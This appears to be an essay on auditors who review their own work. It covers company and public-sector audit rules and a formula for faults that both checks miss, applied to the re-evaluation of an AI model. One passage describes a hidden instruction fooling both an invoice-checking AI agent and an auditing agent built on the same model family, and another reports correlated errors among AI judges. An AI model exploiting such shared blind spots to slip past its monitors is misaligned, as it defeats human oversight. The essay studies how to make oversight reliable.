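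Studies of advisory fees are less consistent. In the reviews that IFAC summarises, a high-quality audit was 7 percentage points more likely when a public company also bought other services from its auditor, but 18 points less likely when a private company did. Gul, Jaggi and Krishnan (2007), in *Auditor independence*, found that among 4,720 American firms in 2000 and 2001, higher advisory fees went with more discretionary adjustments that raised reported profit, but only when the auditor had served for three years or less. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports on research by Nelson and colleagues, who could not rule out a benefit from shared knowledge but concluded that on average the incentive to go along with the client outweighed it. None of these studies can separate self-review from self-interest, because higher fees reflect both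 more advice and more money at stake for the auditor.

### Faults that both checks miss

A second check is useful if it catches what the first one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the share of faults that escape both:

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB)).

Here pA is the share of all faults that the first check misses, and pB is the share that the later audit would miss. If the misses were unrelated, the share escaping both would be pA·pB. The correlation ρ measures how far the two checks miss the same faults. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of each check's record of hits and misses. Multiplying it by ρ gives the extra share of faults that escape because the two checks tend to fail together.

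Suppose, for illustration, that the March tests missed 20% of the model's faults. A newcomer with no connection to those tests misses 40% because it doesn't know the system. Both checks then miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of all faults. The original evaluator knows the system and misses only 20%, but the share that escapes both checks is 4% + 16%·ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0.5, that share is 12%, and the newcomer is the better choice despite missing twice as many faults. The two do equally well when ρ is 0.25.

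An auditor must report faults as well as find them. At a ρ of 0.1, the original evaluator finds 14.4 of the 20 points that the first check missed, and the newcomer finds 12. But if the original evaluator reports only 80% of what it finds, it reports 11.5 points, slightly fewer than a newcomer that reports everything.

| Correlation ρ | Faults that escape both checks | Missed faults that the original evaluator now finds | Share it must report to match the newcomer |
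|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 points | 75% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 14.4 points | 83% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 points | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points | It cannot match the newcomer |

With these miss rates, the original evaluator is the better choice only if the share it reports, multiplied by 1 − ρ, exceeds 0.75. Both kinds of bias lower this product. A lead who sincerely dismisses a log entry because it contradicts her March result raises ρ, and one who understands the entry but says nothing lowers the share reported.

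The answer also depends heavily on how much worse the newcomer is. If the newcomer misses 30% of faults instead of 40%, only 6% escape, and the original evaluator does worse once ρ exceeds 0.125. The tenure studies matter here because, if newcomers are not much worse than incumbents, even a small correlation makes them the better choice.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also allow for faults that an auditor finds but does not report. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, an outside firm hired by the audited organisation 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party 100%. Nobody has measured these values. In the example, an evaluator that reported only 60% would do worse than a newcomer that reported everything it found, even at a ρ of zero. But a newcomer that the developer also hired might withhold findings too, and if both withheld the same share, the break-even point would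 return to 0.25.

### Why separate assessors make the same mistakes

Sending the same people is the surest way to raise ρ. Someone who did not think of email attachments in March may well not think of them in September. But new people can have the same blind spot. If the March evaluator used a public set of 500 attacks and a newcomer runs the same 500, the newcomer will probably get much the same result and take it as confirmation. Shared training and professional habits can have a similar effect, especially where there are few qualified evaluators and they learn their methods from one another.

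Ghanem and Al-Bander extend the point to auditors that use AI. They consider the audit of an AI agent that checks invoices, where the auditors use a second AI agent to help them. If an outside firm's agent runs on the same family of model as the system it is auditing, the same hidden instruction may fool both. They calculate that such a firm would find only 8.9% of the faults the first agent missed, in the worst category of fault. An internal team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records would find 51.6%, or 30.6% on less favourable assumptions about those tools. These figures come from assumed error rates and leave out anything the human auditors would find, so they are not estimates for real audits. They do show that an organisationally separate auditor can still share most of the audited system's blind spots.

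Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among AI judges, which are models that grade the answers of other models. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which left the panel with about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, and Kohli would have expected less than one if their errors had been independent.

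AI models that are better judges can also be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

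Their results also show the same trade-off as choosing between the original evaluator and the newcomer. A panel that mixed leading models with weaker ones made errors that were much less correlated. On one dataset, it still chose correctly less often than the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%), because the weaker models made more mistakes. On a second dataset, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

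An evaluator that uses one of a developer's models to grade another also risks inflated scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake, and so overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge and could not identify the cause. None of these experiments involved a safety audit, so their correlations cannot simply be put into the formula.

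Even a newcomer with different staff, tests and models will probably have a ρ above zero, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. If the newcomer's ρ were 0.1 in the example above, about 10% of faults would escape instead of 8%, and the original evaluator would remain the better choice up to a ρ of about 0.37. The choice therefore depends on how much more the original evaluator's misses overlap with the first check than a newcomer's would.

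That overlap is hard to measure because a fault that both checks miss appears in neither report and stays hidden until something goes wrong. The practical solution is to plant known faults and see who misses them, which Ghanem and Al-Bander propose but have not yet done. Testing auditors in pairs would still not settle whether a third would help. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe two models in which each auditor misses 10% of faults and any two together miss 4.94%. With nine auditors, the share that all of them miss falls to 0.94% in one model but only to 4.64% in the other.

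A single value of ρ also hides differences between kinds of fault. In September, somebody has to trace how the attacker got from a web page to the customers' files, and decide whether the March tests covered the right attacks. The March evaluator's knowledge of the logs would be valuable for the tracing, and its earlier mistakes may hardly matter there. But the evaluator chose the attacks for the March tests itself, so when judging that choice, ρ could be close to 1 and knowing the system well would help little.

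## Company audits: bans on auditing one's own work

According to the figures in the last section, the assessor who already knows the system is sometimes the better choice. The rules for auditing large companies make no exception for such cases. An accounting firm that designs a listed company's accounting software may not audit the accounts for the same year, even if it understands the software better than any rival and would charge less. Legislators and standard-setters have decided in advance that the firm's knowledge is not worth the risk. At smaller companies, the firm may do both jobs if it can sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence.

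### Accept, adapt or refuse

Suppose a firm audits a furniture maker, and the finance director asks it to build a model that predicts how many unpaid invoices customers will never pay. The company will subtract the predicted loss from its profit. The international accountants' code (IESBA, 2025) requires the firm to assess this request before accepting it. The firm must consider who would do the work, how far the client's managers would make the important choices, and how subjective the resulting figures would be. Predicting which customers will go bankrupt takes much more judgement than adding up overdue invoices.

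The firm then applies the two-part test for self-review. The model's results would go into the accounts, and the audit team would have to evaluate or rely on the judgements behind them, so the answer to both parts is yes. If the finance director had instead asked for a survey of what customers think of the chairs, the results would not enter the accounts and self-review would not be an obstacle, though the fee might still be.

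If the furniture maker is a public interest entity, a category that includes listed companies, the firm must refuse. It cannot use a separate team, because under the code no safeguard can reduce a self-review threat to an acceptable level for such a client. It also cannot argue that the sums are small. *Provision of non-assurance services*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that materiality (whether an amount is large enough to matter to readers of the accounts) is irrelevant where the code expressly prohibits a service.

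If the furniture maker is a small family business, the audit firm may look for safeguards. It could have people from outside the audit team build the model, or ask a colleague who had no part in the work to review it. For some services, it could ask an outside authority, such as the tax office, to approve the result in advance. If these safeguards are not enough, the firm must narrow the service, decline it or give up the audit. It might narrow the service by explaining how companies usually estimate bad debts and leaving the finance director's staff to build the model. The firm must also consider all its services together, since several jobs that are harmless on their own can together threaten its independence.

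An audit firm may not take on a management responsibility for any client, large or small. The code's provisions on recruitment show where advice becomes a management responsibility. The firm may interview applicants for an accounting job and comment on their competence, but it may not recommend whom to appoint as a director, or as a senior manager with significant influence over the accounts. The hiring experiments described earlier give a good reason for this, since an auditor who had recommended the finance director would later have to judge her figures.

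For a public interest entity, the firm also needs agreement from the directors who oversee the audit before it provides any other service. It must tell them why it thinks the service is permitted and how the service might affect its independence. If they disagree, it must decline the service or resign as auditor. This is a sensible precaution if professionals are poor judges of their own impartiality, though the directors may have their own reasons to want a convenient adviser.

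The general ban on self-review for these clients is fairly recent. IFAC describes it as new, and the New Zealand standard-setter XRB says it applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022.

The code also covers work that the firm has already done and so can no longer refuse. Suppose the firm built the model while the furniture maker was a family business, and the company later lists its shares. The earlier work then compromises the firm's independence unless it followed the rules for smaller clients, the firm ends any service that the stricter rules forbid, and the firm and the directors deal with any remaining threat. IESBA suggests hiring a second firm to review or repeat the affected audit work. The second firm could instead evaluate the original service, or redo enough of it to take responsibility for it.

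This provision suits the September investigation better than the ban does, because the evaluator has already recommended the filter and can no longer decline to. By analogy, the evaluator could trace the attacker's route through the logs while another body repeated the March tests and judged whether they were adequate. The investigation would keep most of the evaluator's knowledge without relying on its assessment of its own work.

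### Enron and the American rules

The American bans owe much to the collapse of Enron in 2001. Arthur Andersen had both audited Enron and sold it consulting services. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi describe how Congress responded to the scandal by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in which section 201 was meant to stop audit firms from consulting for the companies they audit.

However, the case is weak evidence about self-review. Enron paid Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen also had its own earlier audit opinions to defend. Any of these could have made it lenient. Blaming self-review of the consulting would require showing that the auditors overlooked mistakes in matters their colleagues had advised on, and that they would have caught the same mistakes if another firm had given the advice. A ban on consulting would have left Andersen with its audit fee and its past opinions.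 Moore and colleagues describe auditors who accept slightly worse accounts each year, which can happen even if the auditor does no consulting.

Bill Edge of PricewaterhouseCoopers, another large audit firm, wrote the foreword to Campbell and Houghton's *Ethics and Auditing* (2005). He recalls that many people, including parliamentarians, concluded that Andersen had failed because its ties to Enron's managers compromised its independence. Edge thought the truth was "by no means as simple as that", but he also thought auditors had to address the perception. He had an interest in disputing this explanation, since the new rules restricted what firms like his could sell. But he was right that auditors had to respond to the loss of confidence, whether or not consulting had caused the bad audits.

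In the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the US Congress made it unlawful for a firm to provide certain services to a public company while auditing it. Section 201 lists:

- bookkeeping
- the design of financial information systems
- valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- investment services
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

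The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to regulate auditors, can add to the list or grant exemptions case by case. Under section 202, the company's audit committee must approve in advance any service not on the list, and the company must disclose the approval to investors. Section 301 requires the committee's members to be independent directors who take no consulting fees from the company.

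Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, an audit firm is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. In applying this standard, the SEC considers whether a relationship creates a mutual or conflicting interest, puts accountants in the position of auditing their own work, has them act as management or employees, or makes them advocates for the client (SEC, 2021). A firm can therefore fail the standard even if the service it provided is not on a list of prohibited services.

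The SEC bans the first five services on the list above, from bookkeeping to internal audit, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures. An audit firm must therefore presume that it would be auditing its own work unless it has good reason to think otherwise. For example, it might be able to value a client's paintings if the client wanted the figure only to choose an insurance policy and the figure never affected the accounts. The exception does not cover management functions or legal services, where the concern is that the auditor would be making the client's decisions or arguing its side.

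Alles and colleagues consider the SEC's rules less definite than the Act about what counts as a non-audit service. Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, because Congress could simply prohibit "valuations", but somebody still had to decide whether the insurance valuation counted as one.

### When people change sides

Section 206 covers auditors who go to work for the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or other top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the new audit began. A finance chief who came from the firm knows how her former colleagues test accounts, and they may be reluctant to doubt her. After a year, she can take the job and the firm can still audit the company.

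The SEC also has a rule for people who move from the client to the audit firm, and it bears more directly on self-review. If one of the client's accountants joins the firm, she must not take part in or be able to influence the audit of any period in which she worked for the client. Otherwise she could be checking accounts she had helped to prepare. The firm can still do the audit without her.

Section 206 uses a fixed twelve-month cooling-off period, which is easy to enforce but somewhat arbitrary, since friendships can last longer. The accountant's exclusion applies only to the accounts she worked on, and it lasts for as long as anyone audits them. A similar rule in the AI case would keep the evaluator's lead out of any review of the March tests, whether in September or three years later. She could still assess a new model that was not based on her earlier advice.

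Neither rule deals with an auditor who audits the same company year after year. The auditor may want to defend its earlier opinions, but the bans apply only to non-audit services. The United States addresses this by rotating partners within the firm. Under section 203, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must step down after five consecutive years, and the SEC bars them from returning to either role for another five. The study of Argentine loan officers suggests that the prospect of a successor should encourage candour. The effect may be weaker in an audit firm, because the new partner inherits opinions that the firm has signed.

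In section 207, Congress ordered a study of a further step, mandatory rotation of whole audit firms, which would require a company to change its auditor after a set number of years. The conflicting results of the tenure research in the previous section do not make a strong case for such a requirement.

### The European timetable and fee cap

European Union Regulation 537/2014 bans auditors of public interest entities from providing a longer list of services. Article 5 prohibits most tax advice, for example, and any part in the client's management or decision-making. Member states may permit some tax and valuation work if it has no direct effect on the accounts, or only an immaterial one, and the auditor documents its estimate of that effect. The auditor needs the audit committee's approval for any service that the law does not prohibit.

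The ban normally runs from the beginning of the period under audit until the auditor issues its report. For accounts covering 2027, with a report in March 2028, it would start on 1 January 2027. For the design or implementation of the company's financial controls, related risk management procedures or financial information technology, the ban also covers the preceding financial year, so the auditor must not have done this work at any time in 2026.

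The original text mistakenly applied this extra year to point (g), legal services, instead of point (e), the design of controls and systems. The European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2014) records the legislators' correction. The corrected version makes more sense because a payroll system designed in 2026 will probably still be producing figures for the 2027 accounts, while legal advice that ended in 2026 may have little effect on them.

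One year is still a short time in the life of an accounting system. A firm that finished the payroll system in December 2025 could audit the 2027 accounts without breaching the ban, even though its software would still be calculating the wages. The American list offers even less protection, because it applies only during the period the accounts cover and while the audit engagement lasts. A firm could finish a system in December and audit the next year's accounts without breaching the list, provided it did not sign an audit agreement or begin audit work before the new year. The SEC could still object under its general standard. GAO's approach for government auditors, under which the threat to independence can last as long as the system does, fits the cause of the problem better. It is harder to apply, though, because someone has to decide when a heavily modified system has become a new one.

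European law also treats designing a system or helping to make a decision as more serious than most advice, much as in the scale of involvement set out earlier. The distinction applies when a member of the auditor's international network has provided a prohibited service to one of the client's subsidiaries outside the EU. If the service was bookkeeping, designing financial controls or taking part in decisions, the regulation treats the auditor's independence as compromised in a way that no safeguard can fix. If it was another prohibited service, such as a valuation, the auditor can continue if it applies safeguards and can justify the conclusion that its judgement is unaffected.

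The EU also limits fees for permitted non-audit services. Once an auditor has provided such services for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the last three years. If the audit fees were €1.0 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million, the average would be €1.2 million and the limit €840,000. Fees for services that EU or national law requires do not count towards the limit.

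The cap does almost nothing to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work. An auditor paid €5,000 to redesign a client's financial controls would be far below the limit but would still have to audit its own design, so Article 5 prohibits that work whatever the fee. An auditor that earned €900,000 from permitted services unconnected with the accounts would exceed the cap without having to judge its own work.

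### Why fee data cannot isolate self-review

In 2000 the SEC adopted rules, effective in February 2001, that required most public companies to disclose information about their auditors' non-audit services in the documents they send shareholders each year. Researchers could then compare what companies paid for advice with the quality of their accounts, but the results conflicted, as described earlier. The main difficulty is that fee data do not show whether the auditor later had to assess the work the fee paid for, and larger samples would not solve this.

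The total fees a company pays its auditor don't show whether the auditor must check its own work. Two companies might each pay their auditor $1 million for an audit and $2 million for other services. The first buys a system for valuing its stock, and the second buys training for its sales staff. Both auditors have the same amount of money at stake, but only the first must later assess something it designed. If a third auditor designs the stock system for free to win the audit, it has a serious self-review problem even though it charged nothing for the design.

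The companies may also differ in ways that affect both the fees they pay and their accounts. A company going through a merger buys more advice than usual, and its accounts are harder to get right. If it later has to correct them, the merger may be the cause. Researchers can allow for mergers they know about, but not for every complication that leads a finance director to ask the auditor for help.

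Separating fees by type of service would help, because researchers could then compare the stock system with the sales training. Knowing where the errors were would help more. If self-review matters, auditors should miss more errors in the figures that their own firm's system produces than in other parts of the same accounts. Dependence on fees should make them lenient about anything the client cares about, whoever designed the system behind it. Finding extra errors only in the stock figures would therefore be good evidence of self-review. But stock may simply be hard to value, so the study would need to include similar companies that bought the same kind of system from someone other than their auditor.

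The bans make later fee studies even less informative about self-review. Once the law bars auditors from doing bookkeeping and system design for the listed companies they audit, the remaining fees are mostly for work that legislators thought less dangerous. If a study of recent fees finds no harm, self-review may never have been much of a problem, or the bans may have removed the services that caused harm.

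In the audit reviews that IFAC summarises, buying other services was associated with better audits only at public companies, which gives the second reading a little support. Many of those audits came after Andersen's collapse, when the new bans were taking effect for public companies but not for private ones. Perhaps the bans stopped public companies from buying harmful advice while still letting them buy useful advice. But audit committees and the SEC also oversee public companies, and either could explain the difference.

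Joe and Vandervelde's experiment avoids some of these problems because it did not rely on fees, but participants may still have been protecting their firm's advisory income as well as its earlier judgements.

### Work that escapes the bans

Under section 202, an audit firm can provide non-audit services without advance approval if the company did not recognise them as non-audit services when it engaged the firm, and if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays the firm that year. For a company that pays its auditor $10 million, the limit is $500,000. The audit committee must still approve the work before the audit ends, and the waiver does not permit any service on the prohibited list. The waiver is a reasonable allowance for honest mistakes, but it also gives the company and the auditor a reason to describe new work as part of the audit and let the committee find out late.

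A firm that may not prepare a client's valuations might instead try to license software that prepares them. According to *Prohibitions in Relation to PIE Audit Clients*, a summary by the South African regulator IRBA, the current code's prohibitions also apply when a firm uses, sells, resells or licenses technology that performs a prohibited service. An AI evaluator that sold a developer a monitoring tool and then audited the monitoring would be in a similar position.

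Advice during the audit is a larger gap, which IESBA deliberately left open. Suppose the furniture maker is now a listed company, and its auditor discovers that the company has been underestimating bad debts. The auditor may propose a corrected figure and recommend changes to the company's controls, provided that it leaves the decisions to management. The ban on self-review does not apply, though the auditor must deal with any other threats to its independence. The company adopts the recommendations, and a year later the same auditor examines how well they work. If the finance director had requested the same advice under a separate contract, the auditor would probably have had to refuse.

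This exception makes sense because an auditor that could point out an error but not discuss how to correct it would be much less useful. But the auditor has the same stake in its advice whether it gave the advice during an audit or as a consultant. In the March case, the evaluator recommended the filter because its tests had uncovered a weakness. The exception would cover that recommendation only if the tests counted as an audit rather than consulting. Anyone who copies these rules for AI evaluators will have to decide how to classify such tests.

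Firms also break the rules that do apply. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from the Texas accountants' society, states that each of the four largest audit firms has provided services that violated the SEC's or PCAOB's independence rules. It uses this record to argue for stricter rules, and criticises recent changes for relying too much on the auditor's objectivity and impartiality. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* defends those changes as a way to focus on the relationships and services most likely to threaten objectivity. The violations do not show that the audits were any worse, which one would need to know to choose between a longer list of prohibited relationships and services and a more selective one.

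Part of the bans' effect may be only to make auditors appear more independent. An auditor who built a client's bad-debt model is no more attached to it because the client's shares trade on an exchange. Yet IESBA's code prohibits this work for a listed client and allows it with safeguards for a private one. IESBA justifies the stricter rule by the higher expectations that investors and others have of a public interest entity's auditor. This is defensible because more people depend on the audit and cannot question the auditor themselves. But the difference between the two rules does not indicate how biased the auditor will be.

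For those larger clients, moving the work to another part of the firm does not avoid the bans. The SEC's definition of an accounting firm includes its divisions, parents, subsidiaries and associated entities, including those abroad, and the European and international bans cover the firm's whole network. A consulting arm with its own managers and offices would therefore still count as the auditor. The SEC does require one internal separation, because a firm is not independent if any of its audit partners earns compensation for selling other services to that partner's audit client. This rule reduces a self-interest threat, but the partner must still judge any work the firm's consultants have done.

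Auditors of private companies can still use a separate team as a safeguard, though Joe and Vandervelde's experiment suggests that colleagues share some of the reluctance to find fault with their firm's own work. A reviewer from another firm would have less reason to be lenient about the bad-debt model.

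## Public audit: approving spending beforehand and auditing it afterwards

The bans on company auditors depend on firms being able to turn work down. A state audit body often cannot refuse, because the law may require it to approve spending and then audit the same spending a year later.

INTOSAI, the international organisation of state auditors, set out its members' common position on auditing before and after spending in *The Lima Declaration* (1977). It calls a review before the fact pre-audit and an audit after the fact post-audit. Suppose a health ministry wants to spend €2 million on ambulances. Under pre-audit, an auditor examines the contract before the ministry pays and can object if the ministry never invited competing bids. Under post-audit alone, auditors discover the missing bids the following year, after the ministry has paid.

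INTOSAI considers effective pre-audit indispensable to the sound management of public money, but allows either the state audit body or another audit institution to carry it out, depending on each country's law and circumstances. Pre-audit by the state audit body can prevent damage, but INTOSAI objects that it creates an excessive amount of work and blurs responsibility. The auditors have to review every contract, including those with nothing wrong. If a contract they approved later proves illegal, the ministry that wrote it and the auditors can each blame the other.

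INTOSAI considers post-audit indispensable for every state audit body, whether or not the body also does pre-audit. Post-audit shows who was responsible for a mistake and may lead them to compensate the state or avoid repeating it. Pre-audit cannot replace it, because auditors can check some results, such as whether ambulances break down, only after the money is spent.

INTOSAI also holds that a government remains fully and solely responsible for what it does and cannot excuse itself by citing the auditors' findings or expert opinions. The exception is a finding delivered as an enforceable judgment, since some state audit bodies are courts. If such a court had ruled that the ambulance contract was lawful, the minister could rely on the ruling, and the court might find it awkward to criticise the contract later.

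### The Comptroller and Auditor General

In the United Kingdom, the Comptroller and Auditor General both approves the release of public money and audits the accounts afterwards. *The early years*, published by the National Audit Office (NAO), traces the post to an Act of 1866, which gave its holder the task of authorising the release of public money from the Bank of England. Money still cannot leave the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, without the Comptroller's prior approval, and a section of the NAO handles these approvals every banking day. The Comptroller also gives an audit opinion on more than 400 public accounts, including those of every government department, according to the NAO's *Financial audits overview*.

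When the Treasury asks for £500 million for the health department, the Comptroller checks that Parliament has voted the money, but does not assess what the department will buy with it. Later, the NAO's auditors examine whether the department's accounts are free of material misstatement, and they may also report on whether it spent the money well. If they find that it paid too much for hospital scanners, the Comptroller has no earlier opinion about the scanners to defend. The department also can't use the Comptroller's approval as an excuse, because it only confirmed that the department could have the money.

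However, the Consolidated Fund has its own account, and the Comptroller and Auditor General both authorises payments out of the fund and audits that account. The National Audit Office's *Consolidated Fund Account 2005-2006* includes the Comptroller's certificate and report. If the NAO had released £50 million more than Parliament voted, an honest auditor of the fund would have had to report their own mistake.

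This is a self-review threat, but probably a small one. The original check compares a payment with the sum that Parliament approved, so anyone with both figures could repeat it and get the same answer. An auditor therefore has little room to interpret the evidence favourably.

### When legality and value are the same question

The British arrangement depends largely on a distinction, which INTOSAI also draws, between auditing the legality and regularity of spending and auditing its performance, which includes economy, efficiency and effectiveness. For example, an auditor might approve the health ministry's purchase of ambulances after confirming that the ministry had the money and invited bids. That approval doesn't cover the quality of the ambulances, so the same auditor can later find that they were a waste of money without contradicting it.

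This protects the later audit less than it might appear to, because INTOSAI expects state auditors to check legality afterwards too. If the competing bids were fake and the pre-auditor missed it, the post-auditor must answer the same question that the pre-auditor got wrong.

Legality and value can also overlap within a single rule. Suppose the law allows the ministry to skip competitive bidding if only one company makes a suitable ambulance. To approve the contract, the pre-auditor has to accept that no other company's ambulance is suitable. A performance auditor who later asks whether the ministry could have bought a cheaper model is asking nearly the same question. State auditors are likely to face this problem often, since INTOSAI wants them to establish the reasons whenever a public body does not invite tenders.

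A performance audit can cover administrative systems as well as individual purchases. If the ministry buys bad ambulances year after year, the auditors may have to consider whether pre-audit helps, and they are poorly placed to judge that if they do the pre-audit themselves.

INTOSAI requires governments to get the state audit body's agreement before adopting accounting regulations. This creates a less obvious difficulty, because the auditors then examine accounts that follow rules they agreed to. If the accounts obey a rule and still mislead Parliament, the auditors who agreed to it are partly at fault.

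The Comptroller's check compared two figures, whereas the evaluator's lead in the March evaluation of the AI model was judging a risk. Limiting pre-audit to legality would help an AI evaluator only if its earlier task were equally narrow, such as confirming that the developer had run every test its own policy required.

### Why the European Commission gave up its central controller

In the 1990s, the European Commission required a separate financial control service to approve transactions in advance. The Committee of Independent Experts, a panel of five chaired by André Middelhoek, examined the Commission's defences against mismanagement and fraud in its *Second Report on Reform of the Commission* (1999), paying particular attention to this requirement. Some experts believed that prior approval removed managers' sense of personal responsibility for the operations they authorised, according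 to *Second experts' report on the Commission*, a news item from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service.

Requiring both a manager and a controller to approve spending could provide less protection than one careful review. A manager about to sign a training contract knows that the controller will check it next. She has less reason to read it closely, because the controller will probably send back any mistake for correction and will share the blame for any that gets through. The controller, in turn, may assume that she has read it.

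This objection applies even to a perfectly impartial controller, whose approval could make managers careless. The same could have happened in March if the developer's managers thought less about whether release was reasonable because they expected the evaluator to tell them.

The committee proposed placing responsibility on authorising officers, the officials who authorise spending. It wrote, "Authorising officers should be made responsible, consider themselves responsible and be held responsible." It suggested strict rules on their disciplinary and financial liability. It also wanted the authorising officer to be the person who signed the contract, or a close associate of that person. It thought commissioners should not act as authorising officers, because their responsibility was political.

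The committee wanted audit to be a separate function. European Voice (1999), a Brussels newspaper, reported that the committee proposed an independent internal audit service that would report directly to the Commission's president, who would publish an annual account of the service's work. Under this scheme, a manager could still have someone check a payment in advance, but the manager would be responsible for the decision. The internal auditors would examine payments afterwards without having approved them, so they would not be defending their own decisions.

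The European Parliament supported the recommendations in January 2000 and called for a complete overhaul of the Commission's financial rules (Agence Europe, *Parliament calls on Commission to implement recommendations of second report*, 2000). The Internal Audit Service eventually replaced the financial control directorate, according to a 2006 note in the catalogue entry for a European Commission report (2001).

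It is harder to say whether the old system had worked badly. Agence Europe's *Commission examines report for 1999* (2000) cites the financial controller's report for January 1999 to April 2000, in which prior checks found errors in 1.8% of proposals to commit money and 0.7% of payment orders. After officials had corrected what they could, 0.5% of the proposals and 0.3% of the payment orders were annulled.

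The figures are slight evidence against the critics, since one might expect more errors if managers had stopped reading what they signed. But the figures include only errors that the controller's staff noticed, so regularly overlooking one kind of mistake would lower the reported rate. They also come from the controller's report on the controller's own work. A comparison with departments where managers had no controller to rely on would be more informative.

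The figures also don't show whether approving a payment made the service a worse auditor of it later. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, at the Commission or at any other public body. In a good test, payments would be chosen at random for prior approval, and the approving body and an outside auditor would then separately audit all the payments. If approving payments made the body a worse auditor of them, it should fall further behind the outside auditor on the payments it had approved than on the rest. Comparing the number of errors it found in each group would not be enough, because prior approval should already have removed some errors from the approved payments.

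Without such a test, the argument for separating the two jobs relies on evidence from bank lending and hiring. The committee's point about managers' responsibility doesn't depend on that evidence, but it is also based more on reasoning than on measurement.

### The Yellow Book as a procedure

American government auditors follow a procedure for deciding, case by case, whether their earlier work rules out an audit. The current edition of the Yellow Book, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025. *Professional Standards Update No. 101* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026) listed no changes to it for April to June 2026.

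The procedure elaborates two principles from an earlier amendment, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2002). Auditors should not perform management functions or make management's decisions. They also should not audit their own work, or provide other services that are significant to the subject of the audit. An audit organisation now applies these ideas roughly as follows:

1. **Identify the threat.** Before it agrees to advise a body that it audits, it considers whether the advice would threaten its independence, alone or combined with other work. Before it accepts an audit, it looks back at what it has already done for that body.
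2. **Judge its significance.** It asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably still consider it independent. If it has made management's decisions, the answer is no and the procedure moves straight to the last step.
3. **Apply safeguards.** It can keep the people who gave the advice off the audit, have an uninvolved auditor review the work, or bring in another audit organisation to evaluate the earlier service or do it again.
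4. **Document the reasoning.** It records the threats that needed safeguards and the safeguards it used.
5. **Decline or stop.** If the safeguards are not enough, it refuses the audit or ends one already in progress.

When managers of the audited body ask the auditor for advice that could threaten the auditor's independence, they must also appoint someone with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the work. If they have no such person, GAO treats the advice as impairing independence. The rule is sensible because managers who cannot assess a recommendation have no basis for rejecting it, so the auditor ends up making the decision for them.

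GAO also covers threats to independence that are discovered after the auditors have published their report. The auditors must consider whether they would have written a different report had they known about the threat. If so, they must tell the people who received the report, remove it from their website and post a notice of the removal. They can then do more work and reissue the report, or repost the original if the extra work does not change its findings.

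The second step is the weak point, because the auditors whose independence is in doubt have to decide what the test's imaginary outsider would think. If Moore and colleagues are right about unconscious bias, auditors will often decide in their own favour. GAO lists consulting an independent third party as a possible safeguard but does not require it in every case.

### Advice on a system that is still being built

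A warning about a flaw in a new computer system is most useful to a government department before it builds the system. INTOSAI allows state auditors to give expert opinions, provided that the department alone decides whether to follow them and that the opinions do not anticipate later audit findings. An auditor could therefore warn that a payment system without a record of changes would be hard to check, but should not promise that a system with such a record would pass its audit.

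This line can be difficult to maintain in practice. In *On the Frontlines* (Salah, 2025), the head of internal audit at a company in Riyadh describes managers asking his colleagues to sit on steering committees and help design controls. He argues that the more of this work auditors do, the harder they find it to be objective about the same projects afterwards. He recommends that the board approve written limits on advisory work. He offers no data, but the pressures he describes are well known in his profession.

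GAO's rules give a fairly clear idea of what auditors can do while a system is under development:

| What the auditor does | Effect on a later audit of the system |
|---|---|
| Supplies general guidance on good practice | Generally no threat |
| Points out a weakness and suggests a remedy | Possible self-review threat, which the auditor must assess |
| Carries out a separate evaluation of the controls | The auditor must assess the threat and may need safeguards |
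| Designs the system or makes more than minor changes to its code | Impairs independence if the system is important to the subject and the work relates to the period under audit |
| Monitors the controls continuously for management | Impairs independence, and no safeguard is enough |
| Votes on the project's management committee | Impairs independence, and no safeguard is enough |

Suppose a state labour department is replacing the system that pays unemployment benefits. The state auditor lends it an experienced employee for a month, free of charge, to comment on the design. She notices that one clerk could change a claimant's bank details and then release the payment, so she recommends that a second clerk confirm every change. The department's technology director, who has run similar projects, considers the alternatives and adopts her recommendation. Two years later the system has overpaid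 $40 million, and the legislature asks the state auditor to find out why.

The auditor's advice was a separate project, not part of an audit, so GAO's exception for routine advice does not apply. The advice creates a self-review threat because the control she recommended is part of the system she is assessing. But the department made the decision and had someone capable of making it, so she has not taken on a management responsibility and can go on to consider how serious the threat is.

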